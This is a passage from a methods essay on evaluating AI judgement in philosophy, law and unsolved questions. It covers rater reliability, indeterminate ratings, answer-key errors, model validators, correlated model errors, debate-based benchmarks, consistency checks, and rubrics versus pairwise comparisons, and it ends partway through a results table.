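Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because some of their errors cancel. The reliability of an average of k raters is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For three raters, this is 1.80 / 2.20, or 0.82, and the ceiling rises to 0.90. Six raters would raise it only to 0.95.

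Epoch AI, a research group that republishes LMCA's results, explains that a model's score in the August 2026 version is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that a model giving the best possible ratings would score roughly 85. This corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85²), between the single rater and the three-rater average in our example. The ceiling is probably lower for arguments with one rating than for those that several people rated and discussed.

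The 77% for TASTE estimates how often another expert matches the gold labels, and that expert makes mistakes too. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and the gold label and the other expert each identify it with probability p, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, which gives p ≈ 0.87. A perfect system would then score 87%. If the strong-confidence labels were instead right 95% of the time, 77% agreement would mean that the other expert was right 80% of the time, and a perfect system would score 95%. A model could therefore still improve after passing 77%.

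All of these calculations assume that the raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that the raters share a bias, such as a preference for critiques that sound like their own writing. If true quality accounts for 45% of the variance in each rater's scores, the shared bias for 15% and individual error for 40%, two raters still correlate at 0.60, and the makers still calculate a ceiling of 0.77. But a system that judged only true quality would reach √0.45, or 0.67, while a system that had also learned the bias would reach 0.77.

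Averaging three raters makes this worse. The unbiased system rises to 0.78 and the biased one to 0.90, because averaging reduces the raters' individual errors but not their shared bias. When scores are near the ceiling, a benchmark could therefore rank a system that imitates the experts above one with better judgement, and nobody could detect this from how well the experts agree.

### What discussion and filtering do to the key

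Raters usually agree more after a discussion, either because they catch each other's mistakes or because one persuades the other. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations about TASTE and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 6%, both found the text confusing; and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can resolve most disagreements of these three kinds.

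Other disagreements were about substance. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. If one researcher defers to the other in such a case, the answer key may omit a reasonable view.

The held-out pairs help separate these effects. If one researcher merely talked a partner into an unusual opinion, two people who never heard the conversation would have no reason to agree more with the pair afterwards. For strong-confidence preferences, agreement with held-out researchers rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Averaging the two partners' pre-discussion scores gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have added something beyond averaging.

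But this evidence is fairly weak. The two figures come from 70 and 58 comparisons, so the nine-point rise has a standard error of about eight or nine points, even if we treat the comparisons as independent. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement with outsiders rose only slightly, from 59% for all of their initial preferences to 62%. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Perhaps the conversations mainly helped researchers recognise which of their preferences deserved confidence.

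LMCA's validation set has no equivalent check, because all its raters took part in the discussion. Cooper's solo recheck suggests that many of the changes were corrections, but it cannot show whether the panel then adopted its most persuasive member's view. Splitting the panel into two groups that never met would have tested this without more raters.

Filtering also narrows what a benchmark measures. TASTE's rise from 53% to 68% came with a drop from 328 comparisons to 58, and requiring a two-point gap removed more. In the remaining pairs, somebody was sure that one proposal was much better. But a committee with ten good proposals and money for three has to make the close comparisons that the filter removes. This construct underrepresentation is hard to avoid because labels are least reliable on close pairs. The makers can at least describe TASTE accurately, as a test of whether a system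 can recognise large differences in quality as experienced researchers see them.

Baig and colleagues filtered pairs by the labelling researcher's confidence and scores and did not require the held-out researchers to agree, so some disputed pairs remained. Most of a pair's held-out comparisons supported the gold label for 63 pairs and opposed it for 16. Deleting those 16 would have made the human estimate look much better without making any remaining label more accurate.

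Cooper and colleagues instead looked for hard cases. They had language models write many critiques, had LLM judges rate them, and added critiques on which the best judges disagreed and some that those judges rated highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* notes that this tilts the dataset towards weak critiques that LLM judges overrate.

### When two ratings are both reasonable

Two experts sometimes give different ratings without either making a mistake. We have left out this case so far by treating disagreement as error around a true score. One LMCA text argues that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique is that the selected child would otherwise not have existed, so nobody is worse off. Many people find this idea intuitive, and a rater who takes it at face value will score the critique fairly high, while one who considers the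 well-known objections to the idea will score it lower.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct for the same item. They argue that the usual way of collecting ratings, in which each rater must choose one option, hides this indeterminacy. Suppose 100 people say whether a critique does serious damage to a position, and 50 answer yes. Half of them might think that only "yes" is reasonable and half that only "no" is, or all 100 might think that both answers are reasonable and have picked one more or less at random. The recorded answers would be the same whether the raters were deeply divided or in full agreement.

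Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. They describe the ordinary forced choices by the equation

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the proportion of raters who would choose each response set if they read carefully. The matrix E accounts for lapses in attention, and F describes how raters pick one answer when they consider several reasonable. If a benchmark records only O, researchers cannot recover θ without more information about E and F.

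Forced-choice ratings can lead benchmark makers to choose the wrong LLM judge. Suppose 100 raters all consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable answers to a question, but 80 of them choose "no" when they have to pick one, because they prefer to be cautious. Judge A also considers both reasonable but picks "yes" when forced. Judge B considers only "no" reasonable. Under forced choice, A agrees with 20 raters and B with 80, so B looks far better. If raters and judges instead give response sets, listing every answer they consider reasonable, A agrees with all 100 raters and B with none.

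The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested the effect with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. Nobody has run the same comparison on LMCA or TASTE.

LMCA's scale from 0 to 1 allows finer judgements than yes or no, but a score of 0.5 can still mean two things. The rater may think that the critique does half the possible damage, or that it does either a great deal or almost none depending on how one reads the text. Asking for a range as well as a score would distinguish the two. The benchmark's makers can sometimes also remove the ambiguity by adding context. For the critique about deaf children, they could state which objections the reader already knows. Cooper and colleagues say they may give raters more precise guidance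 on such background knowledge. Such guidance would not settle how compelling someone should find the comparison between the two people who cannot walk, so the answer key for that critique should probably be the spread of ratings.

### When the system knows better than the key

An expert key works best while the experts are clearly better than the systems they grade. Once a system is as good as the experts, some of its apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the key.

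Physics offers a clear example because people can recheck the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists, and graded AI agents on their final answers alone. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% right. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so an answer could differ from the specialist's without being wrong. The key now accepts the conventions that the agents chose. Other ambiguities may remain unnoticed.

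Errors in the answer key or the grading can affect a score more than the model's own mistakes do. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 100 questions from PHYBench, a benchmark of school, undergraduate and Physics Olympiad problems. An OpenAI model had up to five attempts at each question, and the automatic grader still rejected its answers to 56 of them. The auditors attributed 13 of these failures to the benchmark, 40 to the grader and 3 to the model. After they dropped the 13 faulty questions and corrected the grading, the average accuracy of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

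In physics, an expert can redo the calculation and everyone will accept the result, but with a philosophical critique, it is hard to tell whether a flaw that only the model reported is real or imagined. Suppose the experts' answer key is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no items. A system that copies the experts, mistakes included, will score 100%, while one that is always right will score 90%, so anyone who sees only the scores will choose the less accurate system.

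Rechecking the items where a strong model disagrees with the key is a sensible start, but it finds only some of the errors. Cooper did this for the largest disagreements with the best LLM raters. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels contain 100 mistakes, and the model makes the same mistake on 60 of them. Rechecking the disagreements can find at most 40, and the other 60 stay in the key and count in the model's favour. Every correction also moves the key towards that model, which gives it an advantage over models that weren't used for checking.

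Benchmark makers can reduce this problem by also rechecking a random sample of items on which the model and the key agree. Reviewers should see the reasons for each competing rating without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. This worked well for the critique about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, where the reason for the low score persuades almost anyone who reads it. But for the proposal to relocate households, four careful raters had already heard one another's reasons, and their scores still ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

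## Checking answers without an expert key

Experts cannot write an answer key for a question they cannot answer. A benchmark's makers can still look for signs that an answer is wrong by asking other models to screen it, having a rival model argue against it, or checking whether the tested system contradicts itself elsewhere.

### Screening answers with other models

For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 unanswered questions from about 3 million on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Rules about age, views and votes removed about 99% of the questions, language models judged the rest for clarity and difficulty, and people chose the final 500. One filter kept only questions with an objective, verifiable answer. The dataset therefore includes open problems in mathematics and requests to identify half-remembered novels, but not moral questions.

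Several models answer each question, other models screen the answers, and people review those that pass. Nie and colleagues call the screening systems validators because these systems are designed to rule out wrong answers rather than prove that answers are correct.

The validators combine three checks. The correctness check tests whether the answer is accurate and complete, and the facts and logic check looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic. In the cycle consistency check, a model infers the question from the answer alone and compares it with the real question, which can reveal that the answer addresses a different question. A validator can repeat a check, or prompt the model to reconsider its verdict, and then accept the answer if most verdicts are favourable, or only if all are. The main design runs cycle consistency first, then facts and logic, then correctness. It runs each check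 three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is unfavourable.

Testing a validator requires questions with known answers, so Nie and colleagues used 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Five models each answered 100 of them, and the validators judged the answers without seeing the answer key. Precision is the proportion of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the proportion of right answers that the validator accepts.

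| Validator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked whether the answer is correct | 13% | 91% |
| OpenAI's o3, asked the same | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three checks in sequence, three runs each | 31% | 34% |
| o3, three checks in sequence, five runs each | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both must accept | 40% | 25% |

The published rates imply that about 65 of the 500 answers (13%) were right, so an answer that Claude accepted was no more likely to be right than one picked at random. The strictest validator in the table accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right. Its verdicts were correct 85% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been correct 87% of the time.

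Weak validators also ranked the answering models inaccurately. Nie and colleagues compared six validators, and four of the five answering models came first under at least one. Only the strongest validator reproduced the true order.

The main validator passed at least one answer to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. Human reviewers were able to check 91 of these questions and confirmed answers to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, and the validator could not look them up. The rate of 10 in 91 probably understates the success rate, because reviewers can refute a wrong answer more easily than confirm a right one. For all 144 questions, the rate could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 53 has a right answer, to 44%, if they all do.

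The project seems to have slowed since then. In June 2026, UQ's web page, *About Unsolved Questions*, listed nine models and still only 10 solved questions, and its latest news was from August 2025. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 answers, but no confirmed solutions. Its answers may have been wrong, or few people may have reviewed them.

### What acceptance does to the odds

A validator can look accurate and still accept mostly wrong answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are right, and a validator accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose the validator makes some of the same mistakes as the models that wrote the answers, and accepts 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 240 wrong answers along with the 180 right ones, so only 43% of the accepted answers are right.

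The general rule is:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate for right answers / acceptance rate for wrong answers)

In the example, the odds that an answer is right before acceptance are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A pass from the first validator multiplies these odds by 9, and a pass from the second multiplies them by 3. A pass is therefore evidence that an answer is right, and the larger the multiplier, the stronger the evidence. Whether an accepted answer is probably right also depends on how often the models were right to begin with.

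### From solved questions to unsolved ones

The same rule shows why precision on solved questions does not predict precision on unsolved ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3's main sequence of checks accepted about 34% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 3. If the ratio were the same on UQ but only 4% of the answers were right, about 11% of the accepted answers would be right, which matches the 10 in 91 that people confirmed. Precision could therefore have fallen from 31% to 11% without the validator getting any worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

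The acceptance rates may also change on unsolved questions. Nie and colleagues tried their validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that people had already answered, chosen by the same criteria as the 500 unsolved ones, and found a similar pattern of accuracy. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and solved questions differ from unsolved ones. Their solutions, or similar ones, may have been in a model's training data. Unsolved questions are also more likely to have an obvious but wrong answer, because if the obvious answer were right, somebody would probably have posted it.

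A better test of a validator would use questions that people solved after the models' training ended. Benchmark makers should also have people check random samples of both accepted and rejected answers, since checking only the accepted ones gives no estimate of how many right answers the validator rejected. These methods don't help much with a critique of utilitarianism, because the philosophical disputes that people have settled are mostly those where someone could point to a plain mistake. A validator's accuracy on those disputes may be a poor guide to its accuracy on unsettled ones.

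### How often models make the same mistakes

The rise from 10% to 30% in the example is invented, but several recent studies have measured how often models fail together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the relation between short texts, such as whether one follows from another. On 1,000 items from one dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With an average correlation of r, k judges carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some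 of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that pairwise correlations predicted. On 12.7% of graduate-level science questions with free-text answers, every model tested failed. A few of these cases could be errors in the answer key.

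When models get the same question wrong, one could catch another's mistake only if their wrong answers differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Multiple choice makes such matches more likely, because there are only a few wrong options. Forecasts do not have that limit, yet *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

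Adding a second validator therefore helps less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two validators accept false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. In our example, each validator accepts 10% of the 800 wrong answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of the wrong answers, or 8. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 for models' verdicts on true-or-false claims. At that correlation, both would accept 3.25%, or 26. If both also accept 162 of the 200 right answers, 95% of the jointly accepted answers are right when errors are independent and 86% when the correlation is 0.25.

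Choosing validators from different developers makes little difference. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations and found that the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. The proportion of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activations. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and decision models, another kind of automatic grader.

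Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between the systems being tested, because a judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Suppose systems A and B are both right 20% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers from each. If it also accepts 30% of A's wrong answers but only 10% of B's, A scores 42% and B scores 26%, although they are equally accurate.

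One remedy is to check some accepted answers against outside evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that does this when a panel's agreement looks risky. This could catch an invented reference, but most philosophical claims have no source to look up.

### Surviving criticism

If a judge has to identify a specific error, others can check whether it really is one. Many people can tell whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the step before, even if perhaps nobody can verify the whole proof. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark on this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, and call their approach Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. An answer counts as correct if no adversary sustains an objection to it.

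Marro and colleagues tried this in mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas, and the other seven models then attempted each question. The answering model could first object that the question was badly posed or that the answer supplied with it was wrong. If the objection succeeded, Marro and colleagues threw the question out. Otherwise, the model that wrote the question either accepted the other model's answer or named an error in it, and the two could debate the point for up to five turns each.

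The six models that had not taken part then voted. A unanimous verdict stood. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. The models produced 1,819 answers to questions that passed the first stage. The question writers accepted 1,201 of these answers and objected to 618. The voting models unanimously upheld 566 of the objections, and people ruled on only 44.

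To turn these results into scores, Marro and colleagues assume that the chance of an answer surviving depends on the answering model's strength minus the question's difficulty:

P(survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength − difficulty))

A model whose strength equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of winning, and a model 2 units stronger has an 88% chance. The computer estimates strength and difficulty from the pattern of wins and losses, so nobody has to label the hard questions.

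The resulting ranking correlated between 0.82 and 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. These correlations give the ranking only limited support, because four of the models scored above 80% in every competition and the other four below 30%, so any test that separated the two groups would correlate well. The ranking also barely changed when a weak model such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, but people had decided only 61 claims in total, including those about the questions, so replacing them could not have changed much. It is more reassuring that each model agreed with the people on 87% to 93% of those claims.

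The main weakness is that only the model that wrote the question critiques each answer. About two-thirds of the answers counted as correct because that one model did not object. Suppose its reference answer applies a theorem to every continuous function, when the theorem holds only for differentiable ones, and the answering model makes the same mistake. Their answers match, neither model objects, and the wrong answer counts as correct. A third model that doesn't make the mistake could challenge the reference answer when its turn comes, and the question would be thrown out. If all eight models make the mistake, the question stays and every model gets credit for it.

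Adding critics helps only with errors that some critic can detect. If each critic independently spots half of all errors, five critics together miss about 3%. But if a tenth of the errors are undetectable to all of them and each independently spots half of the rest, five critics miss about 13%, and a thousand would still miss 10%.

Easy questions are also hard to tell from poor criticism when the same model writes a question and critiques the answers. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, won every time on GPT-3.5's valid questions but only 2% of the time on GPT-5.2's. GPT-3.5's questions were probably easier, but GPT-3.5 may also have missed mistakes in Phi-4's answers.

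Surviving criticism therefore shows only that particular critics did not establish an error with the effort they made. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave open whether the method works for ethics or policy analysis. It could probably remove the clearest failures in those fields. For example, the critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia would be rejected, because an opponent can point to the premise it misreads. The critique of the proposal to relocate households would be much harder to settle, because the raters who disagreed about it had no single faulty step to point to.

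### Checking for contradictions

Consistency tests need neither an expert nor a critic. Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which asks separate copies of the same model related questions and checks whether the answers fit together. For example, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. There are 18 types of these constraints, all concerning either numerical probabilities or orders of preference. Models generated the constraints, and close to 14,000 passed automatic checks. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the published score. The hand check matters because a badly written constraint could penalise a model for answering correctly, for instance by requiring two probabilities to add up to 1 when there is a third possibility.

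Contradictory answers prove that a model has made an error, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.3 and "A and B" a probability of 0.4. The correct probability of A must be at least as high as that of "A and B", so the model's two errors must add up to at least 0.1. At least one of its answers is therefore off by 0.05 or more, but the test does not show which one.

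Passing a consistency check shows much less than failing one. For example, the probability that both insects and plants are conscious cannot exceed the probability that insects are. One model might answer 0.8 and 0.9, and another 0.01 and 0.1. Both satisfy this constraint, although they cannot both be close to the truth. A model that answers 0.5 to every question would also satisfy it, along with the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. That model would fail on three mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, because its answers would add up to 1.5. A varied set of constraints is therefore harder to pass with a trivial strategy, but a set of false beliefs can still satisfy all of them.

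Forecasters that contradict themselves less also tend to predict better on questions that events later settle, although the strength of this correlation varies greatly depending on which logical rule is used to check for contradictions. Nobody can confirm the correlation for questions about consciousness or ethics.

Gorbett and colleagues used claims with known answers to measure how many shared errors a consistency test misses. One pair of claims was that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two. Two models that accept both claims must share an error, which anyone can see without knowing arithmetic because the claims contradict each other. Two models that accept the first claim and reject the second are just as wrong, but the test misses their errors because each model's answers are consistent and the models agree with each other.

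After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. The rest were mostly coherent errors. A system trained to avoid contradictions will mostly make errors that fit together, so the proportion exposed can fall even when the system makes as many mistakes as before. A developer who trains a model on tests like ACCoRD's could therefore raise its score without making its beliefs any more accurate.

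## Choosing dimensions, rubrics or direct comparisons

A benchmark's makers also have to decide how graders will record their judgments. A grader reading two memos on whether a city should make its buses free could give each an overall score out of 10, or score accuracy, depth and clarity separately. The grader could instead work through a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, or say which memo is better. The choice affects how long grading takes, how well graders agree and what conclusions the scores can support.

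### The case for each format

An overall score lets the grader consider things nobody thought to list, such as whether the city has the legal power to abolish fares. Collecting one number per memo also takes little effort. But the score doesn't show the grader's reasons, and two graders who both give a 6 may have disliked different things.

Separate scores for each dimension give some of those reasons and help readers with different needs. A busy official may care most about clarity, and a budget office about accuracy. Separate scores can also help the grader, though not reliably. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that separate criteria usually brought LLM judges closer to human graders on an essay task with complicated instructions, but gave no consistent gain across tasks. Judges also don't always agree more on narrow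 questions. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 LLM judges agreed with one another 76.7% of the time on overall preferences and 76.5% of the time on 87 specific attributes. Agreement was higher, at 81.0%, on 20 attributes that the researchers chose partly because each judge was consistent about them.

A checklist breaks the judgement into pieces small enough for someone else to verify, such as whether a memo states last year's fare revenue. The makers can write a different list for every question. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, argue that a verdict on one criterion is easier to get than a single score combining many, which requires a strong judge. The danger is that nobody judges the whole response. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study of tasks where completeness matters. In that study,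 judges that applied a detailed rubric to the whole response did better than judges that checked one item at a time, because splitting the work can hide large omissions.

In a direct comparison, the grader doesn't have to decide what a 6 means. A severe grader and a lenient one can agree that system A's memo is better than system B's, although they would give the two memos different scores. Researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model to turn such choices into a ranking. The model has the same form as Marro and colleagues' formula, with the rival system's strength in place of the question's difficulty. If A wins 67% of its comparisons with B, then A's strength exceeds B's by ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7. Adding 5 to every system's strength would not change any predicted result, so the choices show how far apart the systems are, but not whether any of them is good enough to use. *SoK* (2026),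 a review of research on grading legal answers, makes a similar objection and adds that a bare preference gives the writer no feedback.

### Lawyers try both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 51 lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, to test rubrics against direct comparisons. They took 30 tasks from a private benchmark made by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting objections to a subpoena and explaining how a merger would affect employees' share awards. Each task came with a rubric written by legal experts and reviewed by other experts. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

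For each task, a lawyer received three documents intended to differ in quality. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, then switched methods for the next task. Yang and colleagues collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Finding out whether rubrics or direct comparisons worked better required an independent way to tell which documents were better. Treating the rubric scores as correct would have made rubrics win by definition, and the same goes for comparisons. Agreement among lawyers would not have been a reliable standard, because lawyers can agree about something superficial, and neither would court results, since a strong brief can lose when the facts are bad.

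Yang and colleagues therefore built the differences in quality into the documents. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to make each document "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. A grading method does well if it recovers the intended order.

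| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred, or gave more points to, the document of higher intended quality. Ties count as half, so tossing a coin would give 0.5. The 95% interval for the gap in win rates is 0.067 to 0.186. Eight LLM judges also graded the documents both ways, and all had a higher win rate with comparisons.

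The gap in rank correlation (0.758) is six times the gap in win rate (0.127), mainly because the correlation pools many lawyers' judgements before checking the order. On average, 17 comparisons covered each pair of quality levels on each task. If judgements are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time when each judgement has a 66.9% chance of being right, but only about 64% of the time when each has a 54.2% chance. Pooling can therefore turn a gap of 13 percentage points into one of 29. The correlation also runs from −1 to 1, while the win rate runs from 0 to 1, so the same improvement looks about twice as large.

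The rank correlation is more relevant for a benchmark that collects many judgements of each system. The win rate is more relevant to someone who asks one lawyer to choose between two documents, because that lawyer will depart from the intended order a third of the time. Collecting more rubric scores might not help much, because their average converges on whatever the rubric rewards, which may not be the quality the makers had in mind.

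### What the lawyers were responding to

In 99.3% of the pairs, the document intended to be better was longer, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the original had been shorter. The excellent documents' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

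They estimated the part played by length with a simple model. If L is the contribution of length and Q is the contribution of everything else, then:

win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. About 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage was associated with length. The 95% interval for the remaining share is 6% to 57%. Part of the length effect may reflect real differences in quality, and rewriting a document can change more than its length.

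When length is balanced, the model predicts a win rate of 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics on the full set of pairs. But the length experiment covered only direct comparisons, so nobody knows how much of the rubrics' smaller advantage also came from length.

The result is also limited because the prompts raised all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. Yang and colleagues also tested documents that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, using GPT-5.4 as the grader. Comparisons still had the higher win rate, 0.58 against 0.45, but lawyers did not judge those documents.

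Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics to grade responses to each task, not to separate these three levels. In a sample of 84 criteria from five rubrics, 67 matched one of the six qualities, and most of those matched completeness. When lawyers scored two documents of different intended quality on the same criterion, they awarded equal points about three-quarters of the time, so in those cases the criterion couldn't show which document was better.

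GPT-5.4 also scored the excellent documents slightly lower on average than the intermediate ones, at 7.3 points against 7.5. It awarded the excellent documents more points (10.3 against 9.4) but deducted more (3.0 against 1.9). Ignoring the deductions greatly improved GPT-5.4's ordering of the documents but made little difference to the lawyers'.

JudgmentBench is good evidence that comparisons recover this particular order better than these rubrics do. It is much weaker evidence that comparisons would beat a rubric written to distinguish good work from excellent work, or that they detect quality better when length doesn't indicate it.

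Benchmark makers can also use criteria within a comparison. In *CriterAlign* (2026), LLM judges predicted which of two coding responses people had preferred. Judges that scored each response separately on a set of criteria were right 47.5% to 50.3% of the time, depending on how the scores were combined. Comparing the two responses on each criterion raised accuracy to 61.8%, but picking the better response without criteria reached 60.4%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from comparing the responses directly rather than from the criteria.

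### When two dimensions overlap

Dimension scores are useful only if graders agree on where one dimension ends and the next begins. LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical critiques, contains a clear example of the problem. One text praises approval voting partly because it lets voters be honest without voting strategically. In the critique's counterexample, a voter named Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B would express her views best, but if she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so approval voting does make her think strategically.

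Four raters scored this critique. The product column multiplies each rater's scores for centrality and strength.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.335 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.320 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.208 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden differ by 0.16 on centrality and 0.27 on strength, but the products of their two scores are almost equal and their overall ratings are identical. They may have disagreed about which part of the argument the critique targets. Suppose the claim about honest voting makes up half the case for approval voting, and the critique refutes two-thirds of that claim. A rater who treats the whole claim as the target gives 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. A rater who thinks the critique targets only the part it refutes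 gives 0.33 for centrality and 1 for strength. In both cases the product is about a third, which is the share of the whole case that the critique refutes.

Cooper and colleagues defined the two dimensions so that their product would not depend on this choice. Suppose that refuting one premise would remove 40% of a position, and refuting two would remove 80%. A critique that attacks and refutes only one premise has a centrality of 0.4 and a strength of 1. If its author adds a failed attack on the other premise, centrality rises to 0.8 and strength falls to 0.5. The product is 0.4 in both cases, because the critique does the same damage. Someone who looked only at strength would think the critique had become half as effective, while centrality alone would make it seem more important.

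Cooper and colleagues therefore rely only on the product. They still ask for both numbers, because the split helps raters work out their own ratings and understand each other's. So a dimension can be useful on the scoring form even if its scores should not be included in the results.

Multiplying centrality by strength does not remove every disagreement. Oesterheld gave a centrality score close to Finnveden's and a strength score close to Cooper's, so Oesterheld's product is only 0.208. This looks like a real disagreement about how much damage the critique does. Products of numbers below 1 also tend to lie closer together than the numbers themselves, so a narrower spread does not prove that the raters agree. The overall ratings are closer still, from 0.27 to 0.35, mainly because Oesterheld's is well above 0.208.

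### One rubric or many small questions

An LLM judge can apply the same rubric all at once or in pieces. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in a more structured form.
- List of items: the judge checks one required element at a time, and the score is the number present.
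- Criteria decomposition: a model splits a general rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy adjusts the judge's instructions to reduce its errors on artificial examples.

They tried these methods with five models on school students' essays, responses to harmful requests, open-ended biology answers and records of AI agents trying to order DNA, all of which human experts had scored. Dev and colleagues used either a list of items or criteria decomposition on each benchmark, but not both. The table gives the average gap between the experts' scores and those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as a fraction of the scale.

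| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
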